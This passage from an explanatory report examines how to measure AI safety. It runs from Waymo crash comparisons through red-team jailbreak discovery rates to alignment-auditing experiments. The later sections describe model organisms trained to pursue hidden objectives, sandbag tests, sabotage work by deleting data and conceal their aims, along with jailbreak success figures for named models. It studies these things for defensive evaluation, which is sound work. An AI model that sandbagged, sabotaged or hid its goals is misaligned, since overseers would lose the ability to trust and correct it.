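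Waymo publishes a larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 180 instead of 1,020. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or 3 instead of about 58. If the human rates are exact, these counts imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious ones.

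Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. The IIHS study could not determine whether Waymo's cars were also safer around cyclists. Waymo's data cover more miles and give a clearer result, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists compared with an expected 65.

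An earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, passed peer review in 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

#### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo makes three main adjustments to the human crash rate. It leaves out freeways, because its own cars have driven few miles on them. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas. It also divides the recorded injury crash rate by 0.68, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage.

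Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The area used to calculate the benchmark can matter more. In Phoenix, Waymo's uncorrected benchmark would be about 1.33, the same as in the IIHS study, but in San Francisco it would be about 4.6, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Much of that gap probably arises because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo concentrated on the streets its cars use. Even against the lower benchmark, IIHS found about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so Waymo's advantage there is clear, though its size depends on the benchmark.

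#### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall.

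The study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so older human-driven cars explain little of the difference. Liability claims also give some indication of fault, unlike crash counts. Waymo co-wrote the study, so it is less independent than the IIHS one, but the two used different records and reached similar conclusions.

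#### Deaths

Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none is weak evidence that it is safer.

Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo could show a lower rate with 95% confidence only if its cars had been in no more than one. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. The California State Assembly counted two deaths across all companies' reports to NHTSA since 2021.

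### Objections to the comparisons

A human-driven car always has someone inside who could get hurt, whereas 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated how much this affects crash severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, their figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

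Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deployed also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that its cars have fewer violent crashes, though empty seats still explain part of the drop in injuries. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit to the public unless robotaxis increase traffic.

Waymo argues that its service would increase crashes only if total driving rose by more than 80%. By Waymo's figures, the limit is even higher for trips that people would have driven anyway. Its cars have injury crashes at 18% of the human rate, so they would have to drive over 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced to increase injury crashes. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have made, adds some crash risk however safe the car is.

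Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate but warn that beating the average driver does not make a system "safe". Waymo also says its crash data can't establish that its cars are safe enough, and relies on its safety case for that.

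The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which can influence anyone who classifies them. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model's classification matched in only 7. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to estimate who hit whom.

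Waymo also combines results from all its software versions. To show that a new version causes fewer serious-injury crashes than people do, the fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

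### Why disengagements misled

Before self-driving car companies had driven enough miles to compare their crash rates, people often judged the companies by *miles between disengagements*. A disengagement happens when a test driver takes over or the automation switches off. California's 2018 rules required companies to report disengagements during testing if the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety.

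Whether safety required a takeover was a matter of judgement, so companies could count disengagements differently. Suppose a car meets 20 awkward situations in 100,000 miles. A cautious driver who takes over every time records 5,000 miles per disengagement. A driver who waits to see what happens, and takes over only four times, records 25,000. The car is equally good in both cases, but the second test is more dangerous and produces a better score.

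Testing on easy routes also raises the reported miles per disengagement. Suppose a car needs a human to take over once every 50,000 miles on freeways and once every 2,000 miles in cities. A company that does 90% of its testing on freeways and the rest in cities would report about 14,700 miles per disengagement, while one that does 90% in cities would report about 2,200 with the same car.

Disengagement figures also did not account for severity. In 2021, small rounding differences triggered a false location error in a Pony.AI test car. Its automation shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a sign. That shutdown would count the same as a harmless one. Human drivers have no equivalent of a disengagement, so the figures could not show whether a car was safer than a person.

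California has dropped disengagement reports. Companies must instead report system failures that make a test driver take over, and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away. For test vehicles on faster roads, they must also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second. The car's instruments can measure hard braking, so reporting it leaves less room for judgement. Companies could still improve their figures by choosing easy routes, unless regulators compare similar roads.

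### Failures despite a good average

Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin that had their red lights flashing or stop arms extended. In an email to the company, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents that the school district had documented. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software fault that caused cars to set off too early after stopping for a bus.

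Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date, and in November 2026 the agency began to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

When Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. That could be true even if the cars handled school buses badly, because passing a stopped bus seldom causes a crash unless a child steps into the road, so the fault would hardly affect the average.

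Human help does not always prevent these errors. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so people may be no better at this. Comparing the two would require counting how often Waymo cars and human drivers encounter stopped school buses.

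Crash rates also don't measure the harm that stationary cars can do. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. California now requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and to report whether a stuck car blocked an emergency vehicle.

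#### How regulators responded

California's regulator used to have few options between leaving a company alone and taking away its permit. Cars from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023. The regulator then persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The regulator revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

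Under the 2026 rules, the regulator can limit a company's fleet, hours, areas or types of road. Police can issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law, but the California State Assembly notes that the notices carry no specified penalty.

In November 2026 the regulator barred Waymo from all California freeways. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction site, months after similar incidents in May. A day later, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the construction-site incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company later recalled all 4,488 of its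 vehicles.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway-safety offices, had argued in July that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the IIHS study. His advice is sensible for overall crash risk, but Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so the comparison was little help with this decision. The repeated entries into construction sites were also a leading indicator, and a regulator can act on them before a car hits a worker.

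### What other AI systems lack

Several conditions made it possible to calculate Waymo's crash rate, and most are missing for general-purpose models and agents.

| Condition | Driverless cars | General-purpose models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Other people notice failures | Crashes leave damage and often involve another driver, the police or an insurer | A wrong answer or altered file can go unnoticed |
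| Companies must report failures | The rules cover fairly minor crashes | The rules mostly cover severe incidents |
| Exposure has a common unit | Miles, which analysts can separate by city and type of road | Messages and actions vary enormously in risk |
| A human baseline exists | Police and mileage records cover similar roads | Few organisations record how often people make errors in the same work |
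| The conditions of use are limited | Companies choose the areas and roads | Users can ask for almost anything |
| Outsiders can check the result | Crash reports are public, and Waymo publishes its mileage | Most of the necessary logs are private |

The disease-surveillance study found that news reports are a poor substitute for mandatory ones. Mandatory reports still take a lot of work to clean up. Teoh and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 incidents, but they say that reading every description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. They recommend one main record per crash, a standard injury scale, and mileage broken down by month, location and whether a person was supervising. A similar system for AI agents could record actions by month, type of permission and level of supervision.

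Agents with narrow jobs could meet most of these conditions. An airline knows how many refunds it pays, and could check a random sample for errors before and after an agent takes over from staff. The same reviewers would have to grade both samples without knowing whether staff or the agent had done the work, and the agent would have to receive requests similar to those staff had handled. If staff kept the difficult cases, the easier work would make the agent look more reliable, just as easier roads do for a test car.

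Crash rates are much less useful as a model for measuring misuse or misaligned behaviour. Few people try to make driverless cars crash, although activists in 2023 stopped some by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Chatbots face constant attempts to get past their safeguards, and attackers have no reason to report their successes. A crash is also hard to hide from the other driver, while a misaligned agent might hide what it had done.

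## How fast red teams find new failures

Companies hire red teams to find a model's weaknesses before attackers do, because attackers rarely report their successes. One way to track their work is the *discovery rate*, which *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the number of distinct, confirmed weaknesses found per unit of time. If the rate falls as testing continues, the model may have few weaknesses left to find.

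### Estimating how many faults remain

Software testers usually find new faults more slowly as fewer remain. The Goel–Okumoto model, a standard *reliability growth model*, describes this with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

**faults found by time t = a(1 − e^(−bt))**

Here a is the number of faults that unlimited testing would find, and b is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. If b is 0.005 per hour, each hidden fault has about a 0.5% chance of being found in the next hour.

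Suppose a red team finds 40 faults in its first 100 hours and 24 in the next 100, or 60% as many. If the yield keeps falling at that rate, the total will approach 40 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 100, so 36 faults are still hidden. But this estimate is fragile. The team could easily have found 30 faults in the second period by chance, which would have raised the estimated total to 160, with 90 still hidden.

The model also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose testers have a 2% chance per hour of finding each of 50 easy faults, but only a 0.01% chance for each of 50 hard ones. They would find about 44 faults in the first 100 hours and 6 in the next 100. The model would estimate a total of about 51, so testing would look nearly complete even though half of the faults were still hidden.

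### Comparing two teams' findings

Capture-recapture, the two-list method that can estimate unreported incidents, can also estimate how many failures two red teams have both missed. Suppose Team A finds 20 types of failure, Team B finds 15, and 10 types are on both lists. Team B has found half of Team A's failures, so its 15 are probably about half of the total:

**20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

Together the teams have found 25 different types, so about five remain unseen. A small change in the overlap would change this estimate a lot. It would be two if the teams had 12 types in common, and 10 or 11 if they had 8.

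Software engineers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list of defects as one capture. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) examines when the method works on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions.

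*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the basic calculation assumes every item is equally likely to be caught. This is rarely true in red teaming. Obvious failures tend to appear on both teams' lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low. If the teams divide the work, with one testing biology and the other hacking, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also raise the estimate. If three of the failures that only Team B reported are false alarms, removing them lowers the estimated total from 30 to 24.

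Teams that use similar methods will overlap too much in the failures they find. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared random attacks with attacks that experts had designed. On the two weaker models, both approaches did best in the same areas, with a correlation of 0.93. But the experts had chosen from the same pool of attack components as the random search, so this agreement is little evidence against weaknesses outside that pool.

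A developer can use capture-recapture only if it records which failures each team found alone and which both teams found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists these data as a prerequisite. OpenAI had four private organisations attack GPT-5.6, but its account of their work gives no figures for the overlap between their findings.

#### The chance that the next finding is new

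The *Good–Turing estimate* needs only one list of findings, as long as it includes repeats:

**chance that the next finding is a new type ≈ types found exactly once ÷ total findings**

If a team has logged 200 successful attacks, and 12 types of failure appear only once in the log, the next success has about a 6% chance of revealing a new type. At two successes an hour, the team should expect a new type roughly every eight hours. The estimate holds only while the team keeps working the same way. It also doesn't show how many types remain, because five hidden types or 500 much rarer ones could account for the same 6%.

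The answer depends on what counts as a type of failure. Timm and colleagues found 385 expert-designed attacks that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5, each combining components from a pool of 67. If each combination is its own type, every type appears once and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. If they all exploit a single weakness and count as one type, the estimate is zero. Developers therefore need to group findings by underlying cause before applying any of these formulas.

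### How long experts take to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has the best public figures on how fast red teams find new failures. The Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, measures how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. They broke the earlier model with a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the later one. The Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

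Luck alone probably doesn't explain the 40-fold difference. If two models were equally secure and the experts had a constant chance of success per minute, there would be only about a 2% chance of the second search taking at least 40 times as long as the first. A tenfold difference would be much weaker evidence, since the chance of one at least that large would be about 9%.

It is less clear whether the rise means fewer faults. In the growth model, the average time to the first find is 1 ÷ (a × b), so a 40-fold increase in that time could mean that the later model has one-fortieth as many faults, or that it has the same number, each 40 times harder to find. The Institute also cautions that its test measures whether a model will answer, not whether the answer is accurate or a novice could use it. It expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

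#### Results from 2026

As of 26 October 2026, the Institute's blog listed no second Trends Report, but results for individual models have come out. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version.

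GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of testing and repair. According to OpenAI, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before release, but the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. These results show that experts could still break a leading model's safeguards in less than a working day, but they concern hacking and so can't extend the 2025 comparison on biology.

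GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better. OpenAI reports that four private red teams found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which required an attack to enable forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its staff could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made the search easier than it would be for an outsider.

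### Differences between developers and requests

Progress in making one model resist jailbreaks is a poor guide to how well others resist them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of the Institute's red team says that the latest models from some developers take about 30 minutes to break, while others take about five hours. On an otherwise robust model, a jailbreak can take as little as 10 minutes if the developer has not added special protection against that type of request. The Institute also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

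More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, the Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences. Models with downloadable weights are especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair copies people already have.

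FAR.AI measures the difference in money. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on four models, 1,000 of them random and 500 designed by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
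|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the strongest and weakest models is too large to be a quirk of the test, but models that resisted every attack may still be vulnerable. By the rule of three, if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be up to 0.3%. The components can form over 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 might work. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. It found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, although the Institute had developed one in six hours.

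### Why discovery rates are hard to read

How fast red teams find new failures depends on the testers as well as the model. When experts designed the attacks, the share that worked on Grok 4.5 rose from 6% to 77%, with no change to the model. Experience also helps testers find failures. OpenAI's private red teams return for successive models and already know the company's policies and safeguards, so they could find failures faster in a later model even if it is more secure.

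Automation makes red-teaming effort harder to compare. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours in its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra it reports 200,000, but that figure covers only part of the search, and OpenAI's attack programs had become more efficient. Better tools can also break a defence that has held up well in earlier tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had beaten a defence that people had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours.

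Growth models usually assume that each repair removes one fault and adds none. A repair to an AI system may block a whole family of attacks, or only the reported example. It can also work most of the time without removing the weakness. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter in Claude Fable 5 stops one known technique in over 99% of cases, which may not be enough to stop an attacker who can keep trying.

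A new model can bring back old faults or introduce others. Timm and colleagues' expert-designed attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Developers can rerun old attacks to check for faults that return. OpenAI's Astra refused 97% of one set of high-risk biology prompts, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had built the set from attacks designed to beat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks it was trained on.

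Even an accurate rate for one model can mislead people about overall risk, since attackers can choose another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that security depends heavily on the weakest models within an attacker's reach. If five models each take 10 hours to break and a sixth takes 10 minutes, the average is over 8 hours, but an attacker who knows which model is weakest needs only 10 minutes. Strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile when weaker models can't provide the same help. The Institute thinks these safeguards can give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

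### Fewer faults or tired testers

A red team that has stopped finding failures may have found nearly all of them, or it may have run out of energy or ideas. A developer can find out which in several ways.

| Check | Likely result if few faults remain | Likely result if the testers are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same team the same number of hours on an older model with known faults | The team finds faults at its usual pace | The team finds fewer there too |
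| Give a fresh team the same budget | Most of its findings are already on the list | Many of its findings are new |
| Raise the reward for outside testers | Few new reports | Many new reports |

Giving each team the same number of hours makes their results comparable, because a team that works half as long will usually find less. A fresh team is especially informative if it uses different methods. Suppose the original team has listed 40 types of failure and found only one new type in its last 100 hours. A fresh team then spends 100 hours and finds 15 types. If 14 of them are already on the list, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is about 43, which suggests the original team slowed down because few types were left to find. If only five are on the list, the estimate is about 120. Developers can also plant known flaws and count how many the testers find, as some audits do.

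*Bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for each valid finding, attract many people with different skills. But reports can stop coming in because the work no longer pays enough. A skilled tester who earns $20,000 for a finding that takes 100 hours makes $200 an hour. If better safeguards make each finding take four times as long, the pay falls to $50 an hour. If half of the testers then quit, reports fall by a factor of eight, even though findings are only four times as hard to make. A developer should therefore publish the hours testers spent and the rewards offered alongside the number of findings.

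According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on its bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 before release without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the discovery rate at about one for every 333 hours of similar work. One person attacking the model for a weekend would therefore be unlikely to find one, but a popular model could attract 10,000 hours of attacks soon after release, which would produce about 30 universal jailbreaks at the upper limit.

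Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined his examples and disagreed, concluding that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Whether the bounty missed anything therefore depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which could help settle such disputes if other developers and outside testers adopt it.

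### What the rate shows about misuse and malfunction

The time needed to break a model is useful evidence about misuse because some attackers will give up. Suppose, as before, that an attacker has a constant chance of success per minute. If a model takes 10 minutes to break on average, someone who tries for an hour will almost certainly succeed. If it takes 7 hours, the chance of success within an hour falls to 13%. But someone who spends 40 hours has a chance above 99% against either model. If 30 people each spend an hour on the harder model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%, and if that person publishes the technique, others can use it.

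These figures probably overstate the danger from most attackers, who have less skill than professional testers and no inside knowledge of the safeguards. OpenAI can also restrict or ban users who keep trying. To estimate the risk of misuse, a company still needs to know how many people will attack, how persistent they are and how much harm they could do with the answers.

The rate at which red teams find jailbreaks is almost no help in predicting how often a system will malfunction in ordinary use. A customer-service agent might withstand 1,000 hours of attacks and still miscalculate one refund in 50, because resisting hostile prompts and doing arithmetic are different abilities. Red teams can also search for malfunctions, and may find serious ones that ordinary tests miss. But they deliberately choose unusual situations, so to estimate a failure rate from their findings, a company must also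 measure how often its customers encounter those situations.

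## Whether audits find known flaws

An audit's findings don't show how many flaws the auditors missed, but researchers can estimate this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to investigate. If auditors usually find the planted flaws, a clean result on a new model is some evidence that it has none. Researchers mostly use this method for misaligned behaviour, such as pursuing a hidden goal, which ordinary tests may never bring out.

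### Detection rates and false alarms

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed models in which auditors find the flaw. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound models that auditors wrongly call flawed. A developer needs both figures, because an auditor who calls every model flawed has a detection rate of 100%.

Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and auditors catch 75% of flawed models with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and the auditors miss 25 of them, so the chance that a model with a clean audit has a flaw is:

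**25 ÷ (25 + 900) ≈ 2.7%**

A clean audit therefore lowers the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to 2.7%. The table shows the results for other rates, also starting from 10%.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 2.7% | 100% |
| 75% | 20% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 75% | 50% | 5.3% | 14% |
| 22% | 0% | 8.0% | 100% |

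The false alarm rate matters most when the auditors report a flaw. If they wrongly flag half of all sound models, a report raises the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 14%, which would give a developer little reason to delay a release.

Nobody knows what share of real models have a hidden flaw, so the 10% is an assumption. If half had one, a clean audit at the 75% detection rate would still leave a 20% chance of a flaw. A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. Starting from 10%, two independent clean audits would lower the chance to 0.7%, but if both teams have the same blind spots, the chance stays at 2.7%.

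### Experiments with human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of its *reward model* and to conceal that aim. A reward model is the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the trained model without knowing its aim, and three of them discovered it.

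That is a detection rate of 75%, but with only four attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. In the example above, the chance of a flaw after a clean audit could therefore be anywhere from 0.07% to 8%. All four teams also looked for the same flaw, and they might have done much better or worse on another.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game that included sound models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Two of the five models *sandbagged*, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The three sound models could have harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. The auditors missed one sandbagger and flagged all three sound models, so they classified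 only one of the five correctly.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Calling every model a sandbagger would also have got two right. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from so few models and one team of auditors.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game at Anthropic in January 2026 that was easier, but closer to an audit before a real release. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to avoid detection. They added two models without this training for comparison. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does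 the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models.

The researcher classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's scores and summary revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the program averaged thousands of results. The game was harder than a real audit partly because the sound models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs stand out less. It was also easier in some ways, because the saboteurs did some damage in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

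Catching all three saboteurs is consistent with a detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on two sound models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The game is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotaged it openly, but very little evidence that it would notice one that hid its sabotage.

### Automated auditors

Detection rates are much easier to measure with AI auditors, because they can start the same auditing game afresh as often as researchers like, whereas people know the answer after the first time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such auditors.

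The first agent investigates a model freely. It solved the game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent runs would include at least one success 75% of the time, so if Anthropic combined that many, either the runs tended to miss the same things or combining them sometimes failed to pick out the right answer. The 13% and 42% figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent.

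The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The third holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for any worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

#### AuditBench

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses. The run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

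| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Reading conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

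The helper is another AI model that produces a wide range of prompts. Without it, the last three techniques were no better than ordinary chat, largely because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Trying to make models more honest backfired because they often admitted to flaws they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

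Detection rates differed widely between flaws, which the averages don't show. Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. If each flaw had a 5% chance of being present, an audit that didn't report the flaw would lower that chance to 0.3% for the concern about animals, but only to 3.7% for the deference.

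AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, since every model in it has a planted flaw. The agent also makes ten guesses each time, so at least nine are usually wrong or redundant, and a developer would have to check them all. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) offer some evidence on false alarms. They trained a model on the answers of another model that had no planted quirk, then pressed it to reveal a hidden goal. For 12 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, no more than 1.5% of its answers counted as a confession. For the other two, seeking users' emotional attachment and self-promotion, the figure reached 16.5%, because the model often made up a goal of that kind.

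#### Training models to report their own flaws

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. When the add-on is attached to a new model built from the same original model as those, the new model tends to describe what it has learned. An agent with the add-on succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the paper's comparison. The advantage may be smaller, because the best other tool scored 58% in the latest AuditBench results.

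Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with a copy of the model that exploits its reward model. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours they checked for, compared with only 2 without it. But its answers never included the aim behind those behaviours, so a developer could correct all 16 and leave the cause in place. On the UK Institute's two sandbagging models, 33% of answers reported some kind of sandbagging, but so did about 16% of answers from comparable models that didn't sandbag.

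### How access affects success

Auditors who see only a model's outputs can do well if they control how the model produces them. In AuditBench's three best techniques, the auditor writes part of the model's answer or removes the chat format, which requires more access than a chat window gives.

Access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) lets auditors examine its internal activity. Tools that do this raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of AuditBench models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. The tools did sometimes supply a crucial clue. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, but two of the techniques that use only outputs succeeded in 15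 of 16 on the same model.

Weights are more useful when auditors also have a copy of the model from before the flaw. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models before and after extra training. An AI agent that had these comparisons and could ask five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 questions but no comparisons did so for 39%. Auditors of a commercial model often won't have a clean earlier version, and if the flaw arose early in training, there may not be one.

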